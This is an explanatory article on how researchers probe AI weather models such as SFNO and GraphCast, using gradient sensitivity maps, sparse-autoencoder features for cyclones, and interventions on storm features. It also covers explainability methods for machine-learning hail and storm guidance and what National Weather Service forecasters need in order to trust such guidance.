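Xynthia formed on 26 February south of the Azores, at the edge of an atmospheric river about 6,500 km long and 700 km wide. It strengthened rapidly off Portugal and northern Spain and reached western France on 28 February with winds above 30 m/s. In 2014, Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model, to trace those winds back to their origins.

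Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, repeated the exercise with the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), a global AI model. SFNO had learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They started it at noon UTC on 26 February and chose the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later:

$$K=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_i^2+v_i^2\right)$$

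Here *u* and *v* are the west–east and south–north winds at each of the *N* grid points in the bay. SFNO forecast this quantity well, with a typical error of 58 m²/s² compared with 82 for ECMWF's physical model. The physical model did not start from the analysis used for scoring, which may explain part of the gap.

A filament of moist air only about 40 km wide dominates both moisture maps. It ran inside the atmospheric river from west of the Azores towards Portugal. Adding moisture there strengthened the winds over the bay a day and a half later. In the COAMPS map, bands of negative sensitivity lie along both sides of the filament, so drying the surrounding air would also have strengthened the storm. A vertical slice through SFNO's map shows a similar pairing of positive and negative sensitivity from the surface up to about 450 hPa, or roughly 6 km.

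The temperature maps also resemble each other, and both wind maps have an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. In SFNO's map for geopotential, which measures the height of a pressure surface, the sensitive area moved west when the lead time increased from 24 to 48 hours. This shift makes sense if westerly winds carry the influence towards France.

SFNO's sensitivity map was coarser than the COAMPS map, despite SFNO's finer grid, and had lower peaks. Total sensitivity over the whole area was similar, so the network had spread some of its dependence over places that had little effect on the storm. SFNO was also sensitive to humidity high in the atmosphere, for which Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason. It was more sensitive to geopotential than to any other input, both for Xynthia and for two typhoons they examined. COAMPS derives geopotential from other variables, so its adjoint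 produces no geopotential map for comparison.

The researchers then changed the starting state in the direction of the sensitivities, by at most about 1 m/s in wind and 1 K in temperature, which is within the usual uncertainty of an analysis. Kinetic energy in the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and fell by up to the same amount when they reversed the changes. The same changes had almost no effect when moved 20° west, into an area of low sensitivity. The wind response resembled the one in COAMPS, but surface pressure changed less. Wind and pressure are closely linked in the atmosphere, and the researchers suspect that SFNO doesn't link its variables consistently.

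These reruns show that the map is faithful to SFNO. Only the map's match with COAMPS is evidence about the physics, and Baño-Medina and colleagues had to judge that match by eye because the two models differ in their grids, variables and starting data. SFNO's training data also included Xynthia, but this is probably a minor problem, since the storm appeared in only 0.01% of the samples.

The larger problem is that Xynthia is one storm. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, a conference presentation by Doyle and Lloveras (2026), reports a correlation of 0.7 or more between AI and adjoint maps in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. Maps with a correlation of 0.7 share about half their variation, which is enough to locate a sensitive region, but much of the detail could still be wrong.

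### A single point in the jet stream

Two other models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, did worse. GraphCast is a global AI model from Google DeepMind. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of motion and uses neural networks for processes smaller than its grid, such as cloud formation. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compared both with MPAS-A, a physical model that has an adjoint, to see whether the AI models could help with data assimilation, the step that produces the analysis.

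Researchers changed the wind at one point in the core of a jet stream on 1 January 2022, at 250 hPa (about 10 km up). Air moving at 50 m/s travels 1,080 km in six hours, so the disturbance should have been well downstream by the end of a six-hour forecast, as it was in MPAS-A. In GraphCast, part of the disturbance moved downstream, but a strong response remained exactly where it had started and spread up and down from there.

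The backward calculation had a similar fault. Temperature at the chosen point should depend on conditions upstream six hours earlier, and the MPAS-A map has a wave pattern there. GraphCast's map showed no sensitivity to upstream temperature, only to the temperature at the point itself. Its wind sensitivity was closer to that of MPAS-A, though noisier. Its moisture sensitivity extended a reasonable distance upstream but was about ten times too strong compared with that of MPAS-A, mainly above 250 hPa. NeuralGCM had upstream sensitivity, as expected of a model that solves the equations of motion. It also had noise at several heights, which Tian and colleagues attribute to its neural networks.

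A programming error is an unlikely explanation. Tian and colleagues checked GraphCast's slopes against its own forecasts, and their forward and backward calculations of the same quantity agreed to 15 digits. The maps accurately showed how the network depended on its inputs, but that dependence was partly unphysical, as in the convection experiment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in an AI climate model. The model's gradients matched its own outputs, but in the Pacific the sensitivity of the Earth's radiation balance to sea temperature was 10 to 100 times that in a physical benchmark.

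GraphCast's design may account for the response that stays in place. The network calculates how the weather will change over six hours and adds that change to the present state, so a disturbance persists in place unless the network has learned to cancel it. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a possibly related failure. From day 30 of a long GraphCast run, the researchers replaced the model's temperatures with the true values from ERA5 every six hours. This destabilized the run, and by day 60 the wind near the South Pole had reached 1,895 m/s. The researchers suggest that GraphCast may not damp local disturbances enough between insertions. They also point to a weakness in how the model represents the pole.

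### What could reconcile the results

The two comparisons with adjoints differed in almost every respect.

| | Baño-Medina and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Physical reference | COAMPS adjoint, with clouds and rain | MPAS-A adjoint, without convection or radiation |
| Forecast quantity | Average over about 500 grid points | Value at one point |
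| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Weather | A rapidly strengthening storm | A jet stream |

The choice of network probably isn't the whole explanation, because Doyle and Lloveras use a GraphCast map of a 2019 flood in California to illustrate agreement with COAMPS. Averaging over an area must also reduce the noise. If the noise at 500 grid points were independent, averaging would shrink it by a factor of about 22. Real noise is correlated between neighboring points, so the reduction would be smaller.

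A longer lead time may also hide a fault. Suppose each six-hour pass multiplies a real disturbance by 1.5 and halves a spurious one. If they start equal, the real one is 3 times as large as the spurious one after one pass and 729 times as large after six. The same network would then produce a cleaner map for a growing storm at 36 hours than for a jet stream at 6.

The choice of physical reference matters most for moisture. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which can strengthen a storm, but the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection, so some of GraphCast's extra moisture sensitivity could be real. SFNO's peaks were too low compared with the COAMPS adjoint, which includes moist processes. But the missing convection can't explain why a disturbance stays in place in a jet stream, so at least that part of GraphCast's behaviour still looks wrong.

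The two groups also needed the maps for different purposes. In data assimilation, a single reading corrects the analysis at every location the slopes link to it, so noise far from the reading can damage the forecast. Someone looking for the region that matters most can ignore scattered noise. Both studies found suspicious sensitivity high in the atmosphere, but it ruled out only the use Tian and colleagues had in mind. Running SFNO and GraphCast on the same storm, for both a box and a point and at both lead times, would show which of these differences matters.

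In a talk at an ECMWF workshop in April 2026, Penny made a broader criticism. Models such as GraphCast are trained to minimize average error, and he argued that this makes them suppress the disturbances that grow in a chaotic atmosphere. The experiments by Doyle and Lloveras are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, because small changes to GraphCast's starting state grew rapidly along the jet stream, but they don't show that the growth rates were right at small scales.

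### Corrections calculated after the event

Gradients can also show how to change the starting state so that a forecast improves. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this with GraphCast for 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020. They ran each forecast, measured its error *L* against ERA5, and moved the starting state *x* a small step *η* in the direction that reduced the error:

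$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k}$$

They repeated this up to 100 times for a two-day forecast, then continued as they lengthened the forecast three days at a time to 14 days. Recalculating the gradient at every step matters because each gradient describes only small changes.

The ten-day error fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The measure squares the errors, so an 86% drop means their typical size fell by about 63%. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used higher numerical precision and a 32-day window. Those forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days, well past the conventional limit of about two weeks.

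No operator could have had these forecasts at the time. Correcting a forecast that starts on 1 June requires weather data up to 15 June, because *L* compares the forecast with what happened. On 1 June, a forecaster could calculate how the forecast responds to changes in its inputs, but not which changes would make it more accurate. Vonich and Hakim present their result as proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone can find them in real time.

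When Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected states to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. Many of the changes must therefore compensate for GraphCast's own errors rather than improve the estimate of the atmosphere. Their earlier study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave had suggested otherwise, because the ten-day gains in that one case carried over to Pangu-Weather almost in full. Higgs and colleagues cite the work as showing how gradients can expose biases in ERA5, but the larger sample supports that only in part. The average correction strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. A forecaster could apply an average correction in advance, but the 86% improvement came from fitting each date separately.

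### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A gradient describes how a model's forecast responds to small changes in one starting state. The gradients for a moderate storm may be right even if the model can't produce winds stronger than those it trained on. Testing for that limit requires forecasts of storms outside the training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) set up such a test with FourCastNet, a forerunner of SFNO. They removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5 from the training data and then had the model forecast Category 5 storms. It forecast global weather about as well as a version trained on all the data but could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, evidently by using what it had learned from other basins. FourCastNet is an early model, and newer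 probabilistic models have succeeded in forecasting record-breaking heat, which is a reason to repeat the test on them.

Researchers can also use gradients to create an unprecedented storm inside a model. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which reached Nova Scotia in 2022. They used NeuralGCM's gradients to find small changes to the model's starting state that would turn the storm towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. After 48 hours the altered storm had a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything like it. Emergency planners could use such a storm as a scenario, but Hakim and Agrawal stress that the method doesn't give its probability. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and there is no real storm to check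 the result against.

Comparisons with real storms reveal faults that a sensitivity map might miss. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that winds in AI-generated cyclones looked realistic but broke a basic balance of forces near the centre, and that the cyclones' inner cores were too large, especially in stronger storms. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found that both kinds of model tended to underestimate the intensity of a series of storms that hit Britain in February 2020, particularly in forecasts more than five to seven days ahead. The AI models forecast surface winds at least as well as the physical model, so its known equations alone would not have given a forecaster a reason to prefer its wind forecasts.

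### Using a map on the day

A duty forecaster would have to choose a quantity that the forecast already contains, such as wind over a bay or rain over a river basin, as Baño-Medina and colleagues did, because a map of forecast error requires the outcome. The map takes minutes to calculate and can show where an error in the analysis would most affect that quantity. Suppose that the forecast wind is 1 m/s below the threshold for a warning, and that the map shows the wind increasing by 4 m/s for each extra gram of moisture per kilogram of air along an offshore filament. If measurements from instruments dropped from an aircraft show that the filament is 0.5 g/kg moister than in the analysis, the forecast wind should rise by about 2 m/s and cross the threshold. The forecaster then has good reason to ask for a new run before deciding whether to issue a warning.

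Forecasters already have adjoint maps for this purpose. *Diagnosing Forecast Sensitivity of Atmospheric Rivers Using an Adjoint* (Doyle and Reynolds, 2024) uses COAMPS to mark regions where errors may grow quickly. Doyle and Lloveras propose using AI maps to choose where research aircraft should take measurements, and they tested the maps on Storm Pedro, which caused floods in France in February 2026. The largest useful changes to the five-day forecast began near a ridge of high pressure far upstream. They calculated this map from the forecast's error against ERA5, so it too could only be made afterward, but a map of forecast rainfall could have been ready in time.

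When a model takes in observations directly, a gradient map can trace a forecast to single readings. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) traces one such model's temperature forecast for the Kerguelen Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, to individual satellite measurements. A forecaster could use such a map to check whether a forecast depends on a faulty instrument.

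A forecast is more doubtful when it depends heavily on a region with few observations, or on one where new observations contradict the analysis. High sensitivity alone is a poor reason for doubt, because a well-observed region may contain little error to amplify. Maps that show sensitivity in physically implausible places are harder to interpret. Higgs and colleagues suggest that unrealistic gradients during an extreme event could one day serve as a warning, but in their own Lorenz experiment the forecasts were most accurate where the gradients were least physical. For now, an implausible map is a reason to consult a physical model. Even when a map looks plausible, that is no reason to trust the forecast peak of a record storm.

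## GraphCast: reading the features inside a weather model

A gradient map links a forecast to its inputs but doesn't show what the network calculates in between. Researchers have started to examine those intermediate numbers in GraphCast and have found a pattern that follows tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. This suggests, but may not establish, that GraphCast contains the concept of a cyclone and that a forecaster could look inside to check whether the model has detected a storm offshore.

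### From neurons to features

GraphCast first maps weather data onto a mesh of 40,962 points covering the globe. Each point holds a list of 512 numbers, called its *activations*. Sixteen layers of calculation then update the lists, each layer adding a correction that depends on the lists at connected points. A last step converts the updated lists back into weather data.

Researchers call the 512 positions in the list neurons, or channels. Nobody assigned them meanings, and even a small version of GraphCast produces nearly 84 million values in one six-hour forecast, too many to read by eye. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents free software for exploring them. The user draws a circle on a weather map, and the tool shows which channels are most active there, where else they are active, and which combinations of channels vary most.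 For a trough of low pressure over North America, the leading combination showed paired positive and negative patches along the waves of the mid-latitudes. For a circle over the Sahel, the leading combination followed humidity. Channels 360 and 464 contributed to both. Channel 360 was also strongly active over most of Africa, which the researchers could not explain. A channel like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called *polysemantic*, and a high value in it doesn't show which of those things is present.

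A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate features that share neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons. A cyclone of strength 1 raises the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. Rainforest of strength 1 raises only the first, by 1, and sea ice of strength 1 raises only the second, by 1. At one point on the mesh, the neurons read 3 and 4. That could mean rainforest at strength 3 together with sea ice at strength 4, or a cyclone at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. If only a few features are usually present in one place, the cyclone is the better explanation, because it needs one feature instead of two.

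MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this idea to GraphCast's eighth layer. For the list of activations **v** at one mesh point, their autoencoder calculates

$$\alpha=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf v-\mathbf b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{\mathbf v}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha+\mathbf b$$

In the version they studied most closely, *W*<sub>enc</sub> turns the 512 activations into 4,096 scores, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature also has its own column of 512 numbers in *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and adding up the columns of the surviving features, in proportion to their scores, gives a rebuilt list **v̂**. The offset **b** is the same everywhere. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

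$$\mathcal L=\lVert \mathbf v-\hat{\mathbf v}\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert(\mathbf v-\hat{\mathbf v})-\tilde{\mathbf v}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second term keeps features from going unused. In it, **ṽ** is an attempt to rebuild the leftover error using only features that have not reached the top 32 for a long time, so training continues to adjust them. The training data consisted of 2.39 billion lists from forty years of weather. The objective doesn't refer to weather, so someone has to name each feature after training by comparing it with weather records.

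### What MacMillan and Ouellette found

Many of the features follow a daily or yearly cycle. Some are active over deserts in the early morning or along the tropical rain belt. Two follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or forecasts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice, but stress that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast does receive surface temperature and the time of year, so a feature that responded to polar winter might show a similar pattern.

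The researchers also trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, so a cycle alone is not evidence of learning. But most of these features marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features looked more like weather.

To look for cyclones, the researchers compared every feature with maps on which people had marked the storms of 2019 to 2021. They scored each match with F1, which is 1 when a feature picks out all the cyclone points and no others. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. That is a large gain, given that the maps had about 10,000 points without a cyclone for every point with one.

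The gain was smaller for atmospheric rivers. Forecasters measure these by vapour transport, which *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, calculates from the model's wind and humidity forecasts. MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature that activated along a river that reached the US west coast in February 2019. The feature followed the transport of vapour, not just the amount. But a single neuron already scored 0.30, perhaps because atmospheric rivers are closely tied to moisture. A later paper by Mathai and colleagues, *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (2026), reports features that track a river's intensity and persist from layer to layer.

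No feature matched atmospheric blocking, the stalled highs behind many heatwaves, and the best score was 0.1. The cause may be the autoencoder rather than GraphCast. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) describes a feature in another weather model, SONNY, over western Europe that peaked during the record heat of June 2019 and overlapped the blocking high. This feature appeared only when each feature could learn its own curved response. A standard autoencoder's closest match was 51° away, over the Middle East.

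### One feature through Hurricane Dorian

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how much a cyclone feature reveals about the storm. They scored every feature in three ways, using 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 at 2,115 six-hourly times. In their main autoencoder, feature 613 best matched the storm's position.

| Match | What they compared | Perfect score | Median for feature 613 |
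|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Points where the feature is active, and points inside the cyclone | 1 | 0.51 |
| Intensity | The feature's peak and the depth of the low, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Pressure pattern | Ranking of points by activation, and by how far pressure is below normal | 1 | 0.64 |

The position score is F1 again, here calculated as

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap M|}{|A|+|M|}$$

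where *A* is the set of points at which the feature is active and *M* the set inside the cyclone. If a storm covers 8 points and the feature is active at 12, of which 5 are inside the storm, the score is 2 × 5/(12 + 8) = 0.5. A typical score for feature 613 therefore leaves room for both missed parts of the storm and activity outside it.

The intensity score is the weakest of the three. It subtracts the storm's rescaled depth from the feature's rescaled peak, so the median of +0.18 means that the feature usually overstates the storm's strength. The typical error, ignoring sign, is therefore at least 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a feature that never activated. Feature 613 locates cyclones fairly well but is a poor guide to their strength, which is often what a forecaster most needs to know.

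Hurricane Dorian crossed the Atlantic in late August and early September 2019. In its first days, the official record already listed a cyclone, but feature 613 was weak and covered only part of it. As Dorian intensified, the activation became concentrated around the storm, and at 18:00 UTC on 1 September the feature scored 0.85 for position and 0.79 for pressure pattern. Near the end, the activation faded while the storm was still there, so a forecaster watching only this feature would have seen Dorian most clearly when it was already obvious.

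Liu and colleagues then trained four more autoencoders on the same layer, changing only the random numbers, or *seed*, from which training starts. The best feature's median position score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. It was far ahead of the next feature in one run but only 0.03 ahead in another. With one seed, different features best matched position and the pressure pattern. In all five runs and at all 16 layers, however, several features shared the information about a cyclone, and a few of them carried both its position and its pressure pattern. From the eighth layer onwards, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position, as one would expect of a network partway through a six-hour forecast.

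### Strengthening a storm from the inside

A feature can follow cyclones perfectly without contributing anything to the forecast. Liu and colleagues say their scores establish "correspondence rather than use". To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and rerun the model.

MacMillan and Ouellette did this with a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida starting on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly. At every six-hour step they raised or lowered feature 3243 by 5, 10 or 50%, changing nothing else. Raising it deepened the storm and strengthened its winds, and lowering it did the reverse. Ida kept roughly its usual path and still died out over land. Only the 50% increase produced a runaway, unphysical storm. With moderate changes, the winds around the eye still balanced the pressure gradient, as in a real hurricane, and air mass was still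 approximately conserved.

The feature therefore affects the forecast, at least when someone changes it. The physical balance may be weak evidence of what the feature represents because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, the later layers may simply repair a disturbed state. They also say that a supposed hurricane feature may only detect strong rotation. Making Ida stronger doesn't rule that out, because adding rotation to a hurricane would strengthen it too.

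*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) came close to showing this. In seven storms that had intensified rapidly, Gu and Last left the cyclone feature alone and reset either a feature associated with convection or one associated with low-level rotation to its level on storm-free days. Resetting either one removed 2.5 to 3 hPa of the forecast deepening in the median storm. Resetting comparison features, chosen because they are active about as often worldwide, removed less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms those comparison features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was little activity to remove. A random change of equal size is a fairer comparison, and Gu and Last ran one only for the convection features.

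They also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to forecast such storms too weak. Amplifying the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best strength for each storm after the event. For Typhoon Haiyan, a factor of 1.25 cut the error by a third, and a factor of 3 made it five times as large. When they set the strength for each storm using only the other six, the median error rose from 6.4 hPa in the unmodified forecasts to 7.4 hPa. The rotation feature still reduced the error in this test, to 2.5 hPa. Adding the average error of the other six storms to the forecast, a standard correction that needs no access to the model's interior, reduced it to 2.3 hPa.

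### Does GraphCast reason about cyclones as we do?

A forecaster explains that a hurricane strengthens because warm water feeds convection, convection releases heat, and pressure falls at the centre. Showing that GraphCast follows a similar chain of causes would require tracing how its features for moisture and convection act on the cyclone feature, and how that feature produces the forecast wind. MacMillan and Ouellette regard feature 3243 as a starting point for this work, and their experiment established only the last step, from the cyclone feature to the forecast wind.

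There is direct evidence that GraphCast also relies on features that a meteorologist would not use to explain the weather. Some features are active at the same mesh points whatever the weather. When Gu and Last shifted the whole atmosphere east or west in the input, these features stayed active at the same points. Removing one of them raised the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19%, though removing most of the others had a smaller effect. An audit that listed only features matching known weather phenomena would have missed that one.

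Other features have large effects that nobody can name. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, removed single features from a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution. Removing one feature changed surface ozone by up to 24 parts per billion in places. It also changed nitrogen dioxide and the other pollutants, in patterns that matched no single chemical process.

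The dependence on the seed is another reason not to treat features as the model's own concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs on a large language model that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features. Liu and colleagues used the same TopK design, which is more sensitive to the seed than older designs. The problem looks less serious in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 autoencoders on a small language model and found that the features that kept recurring carried most of the useful information. The others often divided up the same region of activation space in different ways, much as two maps can locate a town with differently tilted grids. If weather models behave the same way, they do contain information about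 cyclones, but the specific feature labelled "cyclone" is partly a product of the autoencoder.

The features also leave out some of the information in a model's activations. Cheon's autoencoders accounted for 84 to 87% of the variation in SONNY's activations. For Aurora, Hu and colleagues reached 99.7% in the outermost stages but only about 78% in the deepest, where information from distant places mixes. Even a small unexplained remainder could matter a great deal to a particular forecast. In the Ida experiment, MacMillan and Ouellette added the remainder back at every step so that the model would run normally. Their features also cover only the mesh points, not the activations that GraphCast keeps on the 327,660 connections between them.

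A complete list of features at one layer would still describe an intermediate state, not the calculation that produced it. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) followed the calculation by converting the activations after each layer into weather maps. When they skipped all 16 layers and used only GraphCast's first and last steps, the squared error for most variables was between 30 and 70% of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. The layers then added broad patterns first and finer detail later, as did the layers in Aurora and a third model. So a good part of the forecast exists before the first of the layers in which researchers have looked for features.

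### Who can use this now

Developers can use a feature tied to the mesh to identify a design quirk that they may want to remove, and the maps by Beylich and colleagues show them at which depth a forecast takes on its detail. Auditors can use interventions to test whether a model depends on something it shouldn't, as long as they compare several seeds and include fair controls. Tempest and colleagues built their tool to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then have to test on far more data.

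A duty forecaster would need to know whether a feature's activity predicts the error of the forecast, which none of the GraphCast studies tested. Suppose a display shows the cyclone feature barely active during the first days of a storm like Dorian. The model may be about to miss the storm's growth, the storm may simply be weak, or GraphCast may be representing it in other features that another seed would have picked out. Each possibility calls for a different response.

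That test is feasible. It would use several hundred storms from years that neither GraphCast nor the autoencoder had trained on, and check whether forecasts were worse when the feature was weak than when it was active in equally strong storms. The result would have to hold across seeds and add information beyond the ensemble spread that forecasters already have. Forecast errors would also have to be calculated against measured storm intensities. Gu and Last used ERA5, whose central pressures for their seven storms were more than 40 hPa too high, far more than any error they were correcting. If the feature passed, a weather centre could build a display of it and test whether the display improves forecasters' decisions. The centre would have to repeat the first test whenever it retrained the model, because the old features might not fit the new activations. The display should also be unable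 to alter the forecast, since Gu and Last warn that the same interventions could be used to distort one.

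## US hail and storm forecasts: what forecasters ask of a new model

*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Researchers showed them a machine-learning model they had never used and asked what would make them trust it. Developers had by then spent several years explaining such models by ranking their inputs and mapping their sensitivities, but the forecasters mostly asked for other things.

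Each forecaster saw one of two models. One is a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees, that gives the probability of severe hail (stones at least 2.54 cm, or an inch, across). A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as whether a storm's updraft exceeds 20 m/s, which an algorithm chose using past cases. Each branch ends with the share of past storms on that branch that produced severe hail. The forest averages the results of trees trained on different samples, so if three trees give 20, 30 and 70%, the forecast is 40%. A person can follow one small tree, but hundreds of large ones are too much to work through.

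The other model, a convolutional network, gives the probabilities that a storm will be a supercell (a strong rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. It learned from storm images labelled by hand. The type matters because the hazards differ, and one interviewee associated disorganised storms with hardly any. Both models use the output of physical forecasts and forecast up to 36 hours ahead.

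### How developers explained such models

McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues (2019) collected the main explanation methods for meteorologists in *Making the Black Box More Transparent*. One is permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input among past cases and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. Suppose a model forecasts hail whenever the updraft is strong, and its forecasts were correct for 90 of 100 past storms, 50 of which had strong updrafts. Shuffling gives each storm a randomly chosen updraft value, so the model is correct for only about 50. The importance of the updraft is the drop of 40 correct forecasts in 100.

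Suppose a second model also receives the storm's height and the strength of its radar echo, and forecasts hail when at least two of the three inputs are high. In the records, the three inputs are always all high or all low, so this model is also right 90 times. If we shuffle only the updraft, the other two inputs are still both high or both low, and they determine the forecast. The model is still right 90 times, so the updraft appears to have no importance. The same happens if we shuffle only the height or only the echo, so each input scores zero even though the model uses no other inputs.

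*A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) describes the usual remedy, a *multipass* version that leaves the first input shuffled while shuffling the next.

| Inputs shuffled | Correct forecasts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Updraft | 90 |
| Updraft and height | 70 |
| Updraft, height and echo | 50 |

When two inputs are shuffled, the forecast follows the echo unless both of those inputs point the other way, which happens for a quarter of the storms. Those forecasts flip, and since the original forecasts were right 90% of the time, the flipped ones are right 10% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%.

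The multipass version shows that the inputs matter, but it assigns 0 points to the updraft and 20 to each of the other two only because we started with the updraft. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*, reduce the problem by measuring related inputs as a group. Shuffling all three together produces the full 40-point drop. They also distinguish an input's *importance*, its contribution to the quality of the forecasts, from its *relevance*, its contribution to the output. An input that changes the forecast a lot without making it more accurate is relevant but not important.

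A *partial-dependence plot* shows how the forecast varies with an input. Developers set the input to the same value in every past case, run the model on all of them and average the forecasts, then repeat this for other values. McGovern and colleagues plotted this for a random forest that predicts the type of winter precipitation. As the surface wet-bulb temperature (the temperature air would reach if water evaporated into it) rose from about 267 to 273 K, the average probability of rain rose sharply and that of freezing rain fell. Correlated inputs can make these plots misleading too. In the three-input hail model, setting the updraft to high in every storm changes no forecasts, and neither does setting it to low, so the plot is flat.

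For networks that take images, developers could also use saliency maps. McGovern and colleagues made them for a network that forecasts whether a storm will produce a tornado within the next hour. They combined the maps for its 100 best hits, the tornadic storms it had given the highest probabilities. The probability rose with stronger rotation and radar echo in the core of the storm and fell with stronger echo behind it, which fits the view that isolated storms are more likely to produce tornadoes. But the combined map for the 100 worst false alarms looked much the same, so a forecaster could not have used the combined maps to tell the hits from the false alarms. The ordinary radar images might have been more useful, because they showed a slight hook-shaped echo in the hits but not in the false alarms.

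Gagne and colleagues (2019) examined individual neurons in a network trained only to predict whether a simulated storm produced large hail. One neuron responded to rounded, rotating storms, another to bow-shaped ones and a third to short-lived "pulse" storms. The network had evidently learned distinctions that meteorologists also make. Because the hail was also simulated, the study doesn't show how well the network would forecast real hail.

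### Rankings that disagree

Different methods can rank a model's inputs in different orders, so a list of the most important ones is a less straightforward explanation for forecasters than it looks. In the winter precipitation forest, permutation importance ranked surface wet-bulb temperature first. *Impurity importance*, which adds up how well the questions about each input separate the classes within the trees, ranked it fifth. In the tornado network, permutation importance ranked relative humidity second in its single-pass version and seventh in its multipass version.

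The ranking of inputs by importance also changes with the model. A support-vector machine, which separates classes by fitting a boundary between them, predicted winter precipitation about as well as the random forest but relied mostly on different inputs. McGovern and colleagues saw no reason to believe one model's ranking over the other's. They had already removed the most strongly correlated inputs, so correlation probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

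Newer work has the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (2026), SHAP ranked rainfall first for all four models it explained, but the order of the other inputs differed between models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared explanation methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and suggests that the methods may disagree more as models become more complex. Developers still use these methods. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (2026), for example, combines permutation importance with gradients and two other techniques. A forecaster could reasonably rely on a ranking where several models and methods agree, as the four models do on rainfall, but should read little into the order of the other inputs.

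### What sixteen forecasters called essential

Before the interviews, Cains and colleagues asked each forecaster to recall a recent severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, the forecasters rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They rated each attribute twice, once for getting to know a new model and once for using it on duty. At least half the forecasters rated 13 of the attributes essential in one setting or both.

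| Setting | Attributes that at least half called essential |
|---|---|
| Training and duty | Comparing the guidance with observations; knowing its failure modes; knowing how it verifies; knowing how it verifies against other guidance; interacting with it; seeing the inputs behind an output; knowing what the input variables are |
| Training only | Knowing why it works or fails; knowing how its output is derived; knowing what data trained it; examining its forecasts for past cases |
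| Duty only | Comparing it with similar guidance for the same time; seeing how its forecast evolves |

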